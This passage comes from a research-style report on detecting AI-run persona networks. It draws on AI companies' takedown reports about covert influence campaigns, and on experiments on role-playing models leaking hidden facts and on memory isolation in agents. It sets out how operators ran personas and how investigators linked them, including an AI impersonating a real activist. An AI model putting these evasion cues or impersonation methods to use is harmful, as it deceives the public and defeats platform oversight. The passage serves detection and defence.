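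Agents claimed by different X accounts may still belong to one person, because one person can open many accounts. Most of the X accounts that claimed agents had no followers, and 98.8% still had the default picture. Zhang and colleagues found 141 agents named "coalition_node_" followed by a number, and it seems unlikely that 141 people chose those names independently. The public record shows which X account claimed an agent, but not how many of those accounts belong to the same person.

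## Reports on AI-run persona networks that were caught

The company that supplies a language model can sometimes see what Moltbook's public record leaves out, because the requests for many personas reach it from one customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ban customers who run covert influence campaigns and publish reports on some of them. The campaigns in these reports are real, unlike TeleTwin's invented channels. But other researchers can check only the websites and posts, and must rely on the companies' descriptions of the prompts, the instructions that customers gave the models.

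### Seventy news sites and one advertising agency

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. One of them had about 70 fake news sites made to look like independent local newsrooms, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles and spread them. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and found that the operator had used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' work. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters.

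On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, varying only the tone to suit readers in different regions. Newspapers also publish the same text within minutes when it comes from a news agency, so the timing alone proves little. But newspapers normally credit the agency, while these sites credited invented reporters.

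Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, and the operator registered the sites' web addresses within a ten-week period in the middle of that year. If ordinary commenters had opened their accounts at a steady rate over ten years, only about one in 60 would date from any given two months. Real sign-ups are less even, since a war or an election can bring in many new users at once. The clustering would also mean less if investigators had used the dates to select the accounts.

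The hosting is much stronger evidence. These 70 sites shared a single deployment, meaning one installed copy of the software behind them, and Anthropic traced its identifier to one operator's account. A shared server would be weaker evidence, because hosting companies may put thousands of unrelated customers' websites on one machine. A firm that builds websites for small newspapers might also run many from one deployment, but it wouldn't normally write all their articles too.

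This evidence is stronger for the 70 sites and their X accounts than for the 250 commenters. The deployment ties the sites together, and each site had its own X account. The commenters had no sites, so their link to the agency rests on when they joined X, their profile photos (many of them AI-generated) and the articles they promoted. A real person who joined X that summer and liked the articles could look much the same.

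Mutual support would have been a poor guide to which sites belonged to this network, because they rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. Anthropic believes they took whichever side a client was paying for. It suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, and cites the network's heavy focus on Congo, but only 318 of the articles, or 3.6%, were about Congo. Better evidence is that most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to the country. As in the Grant Shapps case, linking the accounts was easier than finding out who was behind them.

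Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before the accounts had built a real audience. However, the company noticed the first signs in September 2025, and its report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards. So the network seems to have kept running for at least eleven weeks after those signs appeared.

### Persona files and a shared playbook

The news sites needed little memory because each article could stand alone, but personas that deal repeatedly with real people need more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook to promote its clients' political views. The operator used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post.

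Anthropic's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the service's operator kept track of its personas by storing each one's traits, past interactions and political themes in JSON, a text format made up of labelled fields. At least four separate campaigns used this system.

Files like these help a persona stay consistent with its own past, but they are not a provenance record. Claude also chose all the personas' actions, like the central planner described earlier, so knowledge could have leaked between personas through its choices.

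Nobody has shown that knowledge leaked between these personas. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or hundreds each on average, so there were many opportunities for leakage. But likes, shares and comments are usually on public posts, and a persona that reads only public posts has little private information to pass on.

Anthropic found the service by analysing conversations with Claude. It used tools including Clio, which finds patterns across large numbers of conversations, and software that summarises conversations in stages. The operator had told the personas to respond with humour or sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots. Someone who accused several of them might have noticed that their replies were similar, although many real people would also respond with a joke.

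Anthropic's 2026 report describes a network that it links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The people involved used Viktor, an AI agent platform that ran on Claude and gave each workspace its own long-term memory files. They did not share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination, but their memory files all contained much the same instructions.

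The files nevertheless followed the same rules about which words to avoid, which sources to use and how to manage accounts. One person loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. As with "a hat for a fish", rules that every persona received at the start would not break noninterference, but copying later updates from one workspace to another could. Either way, an investigator who could read the files would see that they had a common source.

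Some of this was also visible to the public. The network's Persian posts replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A Persian reader could guess the writers' politics from the slogan, but sincere MEK supporters might use it too. Anthropic found that at least four of the people running the campaign worked for official media outlets of the MEK's political front. It thinks the campaign was likely centrally directed but could not verify to what extent.

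One of the network's personas impersonated a real activist. The operators cloned his Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and used Claude to hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic could see their instruction to the agent, in Persian, that it was now this man. Private knowledge mattered a great deal here because people who knew him would remember things he had never posted. An ordinary question about an evening they had spent together could have exposed the impersonation. As far as Anthropic knows, none of his contacts realised that they were talking to an impostor.

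### Fifty posts at a time

In other operations, the operator's working methods gave Anthropic a link that readers of the posts could hardly have seen.

| Target or sponsor | Scale | What tied it together |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Batches of exactly 50 posts | One customer account and one template |
| Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts, at least 300 false stories | One program that always requested the same mix of material |
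| Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | One system for managing and tracking them |
| United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Central funding, and one instruction file reused in hundreds of sessions |

The Kenyan operator asked for posts that would look like spontaneous public comments, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Readers on X would have seen these posts one at a time, but Anthropic saw them in batches of fifty and also saw the operator use the same template to advertise shops. In one of the advertising batches, every fifth post contained a link.

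The Bangladeshi program asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions in each run. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which is what 100 runs would produce. This pattern helps link 29 accounts, but they were the operator's own Claude accounts, not public personas. Anthropic saw videos matching the material on several channels but could not identify every channel that published it.

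In the Malaysian case, the operator had used Claude to build dashboards for running the fake accounts. A system that manages 1,000 accounts has to include a list of them, so Anthropic had access to ground truth about which accounts the operator ran. Researchers studying Wikipedia and Twitter would have valued such a list. The dashboards also showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but those numbers came from the operator's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

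The network that Anthropic links to officials in the United Arab Emirates also left a public trace when its X accounts posted nearly identical graphics under one hashtag about Sudan on 4 June 2026. Internal reports described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

Anthropic's detection systems and investigations uncovered seven of the nine operations. A group that investigates Russia's Wagner organisation told Anthropic about an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to the Kenyan one after noticing activity by returning offenders. An operator who moves between companies leaves each with only part of the evidence. OpenAI, for example, used an Anthropic report to connect an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to one that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025).

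### What operators wrote to their employers

Operators who ask a chatbot to help with their paperwork give the company that runs it a chance to read records similar to MI5's files on the double agent Garbo.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing status reports. These reports covered a much wider set of covert operations than the user's other requests did. Three Iranian operators whom Anthropic banned had hidden their locations from the company but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude.

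OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users who probably worked from China. Members of one group posed as American workers, students, mothers and investors. They also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, one of which described using interactions between their accounts to spread their message. A user in the second group called the group's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a website with comments.

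OpenAI connected the second group to X accounts for which it had no prompts. These accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that this had harmed their lives. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly reposted and interacted with the water army's accounts. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

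Two people could easily quote the same popular post on the same day, so OpenAI checked every account that had quoted this one and found that they all looked fake. They were all created in late 2025, and most or all had few or no followers. X seems to have suspended them independently, which gives some support to OpenAI's judgement.

The complaints about stolen data are closer to a knowledge trace than most of the evidence in these reports. Many accounts described, as personal experience, something that OpenAI says never happened. This resembles Harold's mistyped month, but a rumour could have persuaded real users that they were victims. Only OpenAI could check its own systems, and as the target of the accusation it had an interest in the answer.

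OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI in August 2026 to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. People had made the website without using OpenAI's models.

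OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation, on 8 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the operators apparently controlled through an invented woman named Mia Clark.

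The centre's local employees seem not to have known that they were working for Russians, and so could not have revealed it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work appeared to be the employees' own original research. Their writing styles also differed because they were separate people.

The Iranian operators worked under the names of seven invented journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications between July 2025 and October 2026. An editor who received a pitch saw one journalist interested in the conflict between the United States and Iran, but OpenAI could see that the same group of users was behind all seven.

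Operators' reports are better evidence of who controlled an operation than of what it achieved. OpenAI warns that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Like the Abwehr's officers, they had an interest in seeming successful.

### Agents built on open models

An AI company can't read operators' prompts if they run a model on their own computers. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* summarizes a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation that described Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups doing this with Chinese models anyone can download. The groups used the models to build agents that opened fake accounts, filled in the profiles and coordinated their posts. US officials told the *Times* that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

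This goes somewhat beyond the directed personas in most of the earlier evidence, though it isn't clear how much the agents decided for themselves. According to the summary, US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to their operators, but it does not explain which traces linked the accounts. It therefore provides almost no evidence about how to find such networks, though it is good evidence that they exist.

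One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but its co-founder said only about 1,000 had been operational. The rest may have been suspended or may never have worked. IntelEye says it was doing defensive research and does not run influence campaigns, but according to the investigation, its accounts tried to sway debate about Israel's coming election.

The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Anthropic found a similar mix at a surveillance company, which had created more than 255 fake accounts, apparently for later use. Some posed as supporters of Iran's government and others as opponents. A search for accounts that always agree with one another would miss some accounts like these.

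### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, the accounts posted more than a thousand comments so that the researchers could measure how often the comments changed someone's mind. The other users had not agreed to take part. The public learned about the accounts only because the researchers disclosed them.

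The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told everyone else. Moure and Strauss (2025), in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, call the research ethically suspect but important because most studies of AI persuasion use simulations or small groups of volunteers.

According to the moderators, the accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. If these identities belong to different accounts, they look like the ordinary variety of a large forum, and conflict only for someone who already knows that one operator was behind them. If a single account claimed two incompatible lives, anyone who read its history could notice, but most people in an online argument don't check the history.

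Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts as fake. A website can detect and remove fake accounts one by one without learning that they share an operator, so this does not show that Reddit had linked the accounts to one experiment.

### Networks that leave no report

A network appears in these reports only if someone caught it and chose to write about it. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody knows how many others there were.

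Reports cover only the networks that were caught, which can badly distort how operators appear to behave. Suppose half of 100 networks reuse obvious templates and half do not. If investigators catch 40% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will report on 20 networks that reuse obvious templates and one that does not. A reader of those reports would conclude that about 95% of networks use obvious templates, when only half do.

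The evidence in a report also depends on who wrote it. AI companies can read prompts, so their reports discuss prompts and templates heavily. A social media company sees network addresses and login times, and would presumably describe the same operations in those terms. *The New York Times* could rely on officials and the people it interviewed.

This may partly explain why investigators in these cases hardly ever found the links by noticing that a persona knew too much. An investigator who can see one customer writing for seven journalists doesn't need to ask how one of them learned a particular fact. People like Harold, who might notice a knowledge leak, don't publish threat reports, so the personas in these networks may have leaked knowledge often without anyone recording it.

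*Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, describes earlier predictions that AI would make influence campaigns more persuasive and harder to discover. A list of discovered campaigns is a poor test of the second prediction because it omits any campaigns that AI helped keep hidden.

Most information about networks that escaped exposure comes from their operators. Masterman described MI5's agents after the war, and the Zurich researchers described their accounts after the experiment. Commercial operators with paying clients do not have the same reasons to disclose their work.

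## Experiments on whether models keep to what a character knows

Reports on real networks can't show how often personas leak knowledge, because hardly anyone outside an operation knows what each persona was supposed to know. In an experiment, the researcher decides what a character is supposed to know, has a model speak as that character, makes sure the model has a fact the character lacks, and checks whether the fact affects what the character says or does.

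A fact the character shouldn't know can be in the model's weights or, like Harold's message to Ruth, in its context. Much of the early research tested facts in the weights, because famous novels supply thousands of facts that a model has already learned and a character shouldn't know.

### Characters who don't know the ending

In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models play characters at a fixed moment in a story. Harry Potter in his fifth year at school should not know whom he will marry, but a model trained on text about the whole series has that information. The researchers generated 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels. Some were about the character's future, and others were about past events that the character had attended, missed or ought to know about.

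The instructions explicitly prohibited mentioning anything from the character's future. In a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, still handled only 46% of those about the future correctly. Giving it relevant passages from before that point in the story raised this to just 51%. The model's weights still contained the rest of the story, so restricting the retrieved passages made little difference.

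A separate step helped much more. The model first worked out whether the event in the question came before or after the character's point in time. If it came after, the software added a hint that the character should not answer. This raised GPT-4o's score on future events to 94.5%, but its score on events the character had attended fell from 90% to 83%.

If Tess says she left school at fifteen but explains drainage law from memory, a reader may suspect that a model writes her posts. But that would be little evidence that she and Colin share an operator, as in the Adam Smith example.

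### Recognising a limit and answering anyway

A model might fail these tests because it can't tell what the character knows, or because it can tell but answers anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested for these causes separately, using 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. In one run, the model played William Shakespeare and had to say whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, the model, again playing Shakespeare, got a multiple-choice question about who taught Harmon to play chess, and the correct choice was "I cannot answer that question".

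| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer | Recognised the limit but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

For all six models, most wrong answers were to questions where the model had recognised the limit of the character's knowledge in the other run. But results varied widely by type of question, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway on 4.5% of questions about modern things such as smartphones, compared with 87.8% of those about particular people and characters.

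A model can also answer a question beyond its character's knowledge without revealing the true answer. On the questions about particular people, GPT-4o recognised the limit of the character's knowledge and answered anyway about 571 times, but only 60 of those answers were true. Each question offered one true answer and three false ones besides the option to decline, so guessing at random among the four would have produced about 143 true answers. GPT-4o may have avoided some answers because they were true, in which case its choices still depended on knowledge the character lacked.

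GPT-5.5 leaked far more. It answered anyway about 643 times, and 519 of those answers were correct. When the same model played the person in question, it got 510 of those 519 facts right again, so it was clearly not guessing.

GPT-4o did much better when both questions came in the same conversation. Once it had replied that the character didn't know the person, it declined 80.6% of the follow-up questions, up from 10.4%. Han and colleagues warn that it may simply have been staying consistent with its previous reply.

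### One writer for every character

An operator who uses one model for Ruth, Colin and Tess could have it write all three parts at once, or run it separately for each persona. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared these arrangements using GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find a friend they share. In the first arrangement, a single run of the model is given both lists and writes the whole conversation. In the second, each stranger has a separate run that is given only that stranger's list.

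The single writer brought up the shared friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate runs. In one of its conversations, a guest called Donovan brings up friends and immediately asks whether the other guest knows Jacob, their shared friend. Donovan knows Jacob, so he says nothing he couldn't know, but it is suspicious that he picks Jacob first. If he had five friends and no inside knowledge, he would do that only a fifth of the time. A central planner that sends Colin to just the right discussion would leak knowledge in the same way.

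A single writer also made characters more agreeable. Buyers and sellers reached a deal in 94% of the conversations it wrote, but in 30% of those between separate runs. Shared information doesn't fully explain the difference, because separate runs that could see each other's secrets still did worse at bargaining than the single writer.

A model can keep this agreeable style even when it no longer writes all the characters together. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on conversations by a single writer and then ran it separately for each character, the share of deals rose to 93%. The model barely improved at finding the shared friend, because it had learned to name someone early but lacked the information to name the right person. Personas with separate contexts might therefore still support one another unusually often if their model had learned from conversations like these.

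People who compared the conversations judged the single writer's more natural, so a reader might not notice anything wrong with them. Zhou and colleagues also found that the original code for *Generative Agents*, the simulated town where news of a Valentine's Day party spread, used a single writer for conversations. Its characters had separate memory stores, but those alone would not have kept one character's knowledge out of another's lines.

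### Changing only the hidden fact

Later research measured the leak more directly and on much newer models. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses 480 short scenes, each with a twin that differs only in a hidden fact. In one scene, someone says that a glove is in the church, and in its twin, someone says that a broom is in the stairwell. The model's context includes this remark but marks it as something the character could not hear. A companion then asks the character about it.

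The score is

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name its twin's fact

If the character guesses "the church", the guess counts as a hit in one scene and a miss in the other, so it cancels out. A score of 100 percentage points means every reply names the hidden fact, and zero means the replies name it no more often than guessing would. The comparison comes close to testing noninterference, because the two scenes differ only in what the character shouldn't know.

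Zhang tested 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion weights each. On a final set of scenes with newly invented characters, the models' average net use was 74.7 points for speech the character couldn't hear, 72.0 for private messages to someone else, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in a language the character didn't understand. The private messages are the closest match to Harold's message to Ruth.

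As in CHARM, the models usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the character had access to the fact. In scenes where they did, net use of the fact was still 60.7 points. Sometimes a single reply contradicted itself. One character who overheard a conversation in a foreign language said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot.

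Models used the secret even when the companion didn't ask for it. In an earlier set of scenes, net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what someone had said and 50.1 when the companion only asked what to do next. Four models also had to choose where the character should search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other changed how often they chose a given place by 49 to 63 points.

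Most proprietary models, which are available only through the company's service, did far better. Zhang tested six on unheard and foreign speech, and five never scored above 9 points. They used facts the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26.0 points when the scene listed only which languages the character spoke, but 3.0 when Zhang allowed it more reasoning before it replied. Zhang didn't test any of the six on the private messages.

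Size does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from China, scored 71.2 points for foreign speech and 78.3 for unheard speech. If the downloadable Chinese models in the 2026 *New York Times* investigation behaved like the ones Zhang tested, they would be more likely to leak knowledge between personas that shared a context.

### Results that depend on the layout

Two of the open-weight models seemed to respect the limits on what a character knows in one set of scenes but broke them in another. Zhang swapped features between the two sets to find out why. Changing only the layout of the scene's information raised Gemma-4-31B's score for unheard speech from zero to 62 points. On 96 new scenes, the same change raised it from zero to 96 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the description of the character mattered more than the layout, raising its score from 9 points to 68.

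Some proprietary models were also affected. When Zhang changed the layout, character description, general instructions and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four stayed at or below 1 point.

A low score in one test is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would behave in a persona operation, which would have its own prompts and way of storing notes. Even an operation that had checked its personas for leaks could start leaking after a minor software change.

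Zhang suspects that the models learned this habit from fiction, where a narrator often tells the reader things the characters missed. In line with this, models writing a line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models playing the character. In the foreign and unheard scenes, net use was 76 and 81 points when models wrote as the author, compared with 82 and 87 when they played the character. These experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they can't establish what happened inside the models.

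### Ignoring a fact or never receiving it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what the character doesn't know. When Zhang added a rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand, net use fell by about 20 points but stayed above 60. The models also became 9 points less likely to use facts the character was allowed to know. Letting the models reason first made no real difference for foreign speech. For unheard speech, it lowered net use by 8.5 points, but one model accounted for nearly all of that drop.

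In *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a model first reduces the context to what a character knows and then answers a question about that character's beliefs. This perspective filtering clearly improved results on tests of reasoning about other minds. Zhang adapted it for dialogue by having the model list what the character could perceive and then reply from the list.

The list cut net use by 64.7% on average and hardly affected permitted facts, but it worked only when the model kept the secret off the list. For foreign speech, one model included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists and another in 53%. When Zhang had models rewrite the scene from the character's point of view instead, they often removed too much and became 41.2 points less likely to use private messages the character was allowed to read. A persona with this filter might forget its own conversations, as Jerry seemed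 to on the Hong Kong forum.

All these methods still include the secret in the model's input at some point. Zhang's most effective remedy used ordinary software to remove the secret before the text reached the model, based on the scene's record of who could perceive what. Average net use across the open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero, with no loss of permitted facts. The software also kept whatever the character could still observe, so a private message became the fact that someone had sent one. Similarly, if Ruth thanked Harold on the forum for his message, Colin should be able to see the thanks. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leak, but the characters then mentioned the visible part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the software kept it.

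*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReverieMem, a system that applies the same idea to whole novels. Each stored fact has a list of the characters who could know it because they experienced it, saw it happen, or belong to a group that knows it, or because everyone knows it. The system retrieves only facts whose list includes the character who is speaking. The researchers tested it on eight novels, with 2,442 questions the character could answer and 1,944 the character should decline.

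| System | Answered correctly when allowed | Declined when required | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, the best rival | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without the limit on who sees what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem with its lists scrambled | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6 |

The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean:

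combined = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions of each kind and a₁ and a₂ are the scores on them. It is low if either score is low, so a system can't do well by refusing everything. A version of ReverieMem without its store of facts declined 93.1% of the forbidden questions but answered only 10.8% of the permitted ones, for a combined score of 17.8.

The test probably overstates how well ReverieMem works, because the same system of visibility labels determines both what it may retrieve and which answers count as correct. Even so, ReverieMem answered 18.8% of the forbidden questions. Some of the novels are as famous as *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, so the model may have known those answers from its weights, which a retrieval filter cannot change. MENTOR, another system that Zhang mentions, gives each role its own memory instead of labelling facts in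 a shared memory.

A model told to ignore Harold's message might still write differently because of it. Withholding the message prevents this, as long as nothing else in the model's context depends on it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a secret in the context can affect a model's ordinary replies even when the model refuses to state it. Zhang's scoring would miss most such effects, because it counts only named objects and places. For example, if Colin stopped recommending the bakery without explanation, his leakage score would be zero.

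Withholding information also depends on accurate records of who had access to it. Each of Zhang's scenes contained only one event, and the record of who could perceive it was always correct. Keeping records that accurate would be much harder over months of conversations and summaries.

### From short scenes to months of posts

The longest conversations in Zhang's study added four neutral exchanges between the hidden event and the question. Net use stayed between 51 and 71 points, and for foreign speech it rose. None of these studies tested a character for months, with hundreds of secrets and several other characters to keep apart. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2026) found that models drift out of their assigned personas as a dialogue goes on, especially when they also have a task to complete. Losing a persona is not the same as leaking secrets, but the finding gives some reason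 to expect worse results over longer periods.

Even a very low leak rate could matter over that time. Zhang collected 576 replies from each proprietary model in each main condition. If a model leaked in none of them, its true leak rate could still be about 0.5%, assuming the replies were independent. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak over 200 occasions when a secret was relevant would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

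But an ordinary reader may not recognize a leak that a scorer counts. Zhang's two human annotators nearly always agreed with the automatic scorer about whether a reply used the hidden fact, but they could see a list of the possible facts. Forum members have no such list, and they rarely ask a stranger directly about a message that someone else received.

If one leak in 50 reaches someone who, like Harold, knows the fact was private and notices the leak, a persona that leaks 0.5% of the time would have about a 2% chance of giving itself away over the same 200 occasions. The chance would be about 87% for a persona that leaks half the time, as many open-weight models did in these tests.

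## Tests of separate memories in AI agents

In Zhang's experiments, the most effective way to keep a secret out of a character's replies was to remove it before giving the model any text. That only works if the memory software can identify whose secret it is. The closest measurements of such software come from AI assistants with many users, where a company has to keep one user's memories out of another's conversations. Storing and retrieving notes for Ruth and Colin is much the same problem. The comparison doesn't hold for plans and lessons, because an operator's personas all serve the same aim, while an assistant's users have separate ones.

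### One store or many

The usual design puts everyone's memories in one store and tags each entry with its owner. In *AIM* (2026), each entry names its user and AI agent and is marked public or private. The software searches the shared store but returns only entries the current user may see.

The alternative is a separate store for each user. A search of Colin's store can't return Ruth's note, even if a programmer forgets the filter. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RedMem-Store*, explain why this is impractical for RedNote, a social network with 400 million users. About 73% of the users had ten memories or fewer. Separate collections for these users in an ordinary database took up 8,327 times as much disk space as the memories themselves, and a single machine could not create more than about 10,000 collections. A single shared collection avoided this waste, but each search read 25 times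 as much data when the collection grew from 400,000 users to 400 million. The researchers therefore built a system in which users share files but each search reads only one user's part.

Few operators would have too many personas to afford a separate memory store for each. The persona networks in Anthropic's reports had at most about 1,000 fake accounts. An operator who pools the personas' notes is more likely to do it for convenience than to save money.

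*User as Engram* (2026) describes a system that stores each user's facts as a small set of changes to the model itself. The software applies one user's changes, produces the reply, and then restores the original values. Two users' facts are never in the model together, so neither user can receive the other's. Any remaining overlap is coincidence, such as two users having the same favourite spice.

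### When the filter misses

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a pooled memory store is not filtered by owner. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and stored 763 of the users' past logins together. When the software retrieved the five most relevant notes for a task, these included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task required. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of setting up the notes and the search, and only dividing the store by user eliminated the problem. The users' notes were easy to confuse because they covered the same few apps. Personas on one forum would probably be just as exposed, since Ruth, Colin and Tess all keep notes about the same car park.

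However, the agents rarely acted on what they retrieved. One model, DeepSeek Flash, used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. Misuse was common only when the user's own login was missing and the notes presented a single other login as the user's. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs in those conditions. When the notes differed only in whether they named the owner, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. Naming the wrong owner restored much of the misuse.

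These results are more encouraging than Zhang's, in which open-weight models freely used private messages that the context marked as someone else's. One possible reason is that AppWorld's agents could look up the correct password instead. Another is that logging in is a distinct step, whereas a model can accidentally reveal a fact in a sentence about something else.

A filter may also cover only some routes into the store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live service that divided its agents into groups. About 44% of searches for another group's entry still returned it, and one in seven searches within a group missed an entry they should have found. Agents could also fetch another group's entry by its ID without permission. The developers fixed this route a day later, and none of 36 further requests succeeded. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware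 Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that another system, AgentMemory, failed to keep users' memories separate. According to a later bug report, its shared search did not filter by agent.

Owner tags can disappear when software rewrites a memory. In an example from *Entity-Collision* (2026), Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at three o'clock. The software extracted this as a fact but left the owner blank, and the system treated entries without an owner as shared. The developers found the mistake before it affected any outside user and fixed it with one line of code.

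*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a system with a safer default. If an entry's sharing setting is missing or garbled, only the agent that wrote the entry can read it. One central program enforces this, so no agent can skip the check. In 450 trials with every entry set to private, no entry reached another agent. During development, though, the system had mixed up users when several trials ran at once, because it sometimes used an agent's identity in place of the user's. Mistaking one user for another can expose the wrong person's notes even if the filter works perfectly.

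### Checking before the model reads

In their survey, Lin and colleagues describe *MemLeak* (2026), in which Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues ran experiments with invented users. When the users' memories were pooled in one store, searches for one user returned other users' entries. Any one of three measures could stop this: dividing the store by user, filtering by owner during the search, or checking each result's owner before adding it to the context.

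The last of these would catch an entry that a faulty search had let through. But it relies on the same tags as the filter, so neither would reliably protect Alice's appointment if the owner's name were missing. A separate store would protect it, as long as the software saved the extracted fact back to the right store.

Liu used 79 synthetic scenarios to test the audience rule described earlier, including some that left it unclear who was present. No forbidden fact entered the context, and the permitted facts did so in every scenario. Liu acknowledges that the absence of leaks follows from the rule itself, since the software compares lists of names without relying on the model's judgement. The test is therefore evidence that the program follows its rule, but not that the lists would be correct in ordinary use.

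Recording a note's audience is also more precise than recording one owner. Suppose Harold had told Ruth and Colin about the bakery in a group message. A note tagged only with Ruth's name would be hidden from Colin, who might then act surprised by the news in front of Harold.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents in 1,000 scenarios and found a leakage rate of 68.8% in the messages between agents. Auditing only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the violations. Fairoze and colleagues could sometimes tell from routine replies that a stored memory had been in the context, even though the replies never mentioned it.

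A weaker measure leaves all the memories in the context but sorts them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one user's memories at a time, where the danger is that, for example, a fact about health affects an answer about money. Its test cases came from *PersistBench* (2026), which counts a leak when a memory from an irrelevant part of the user's life inappropriately influences the reply.

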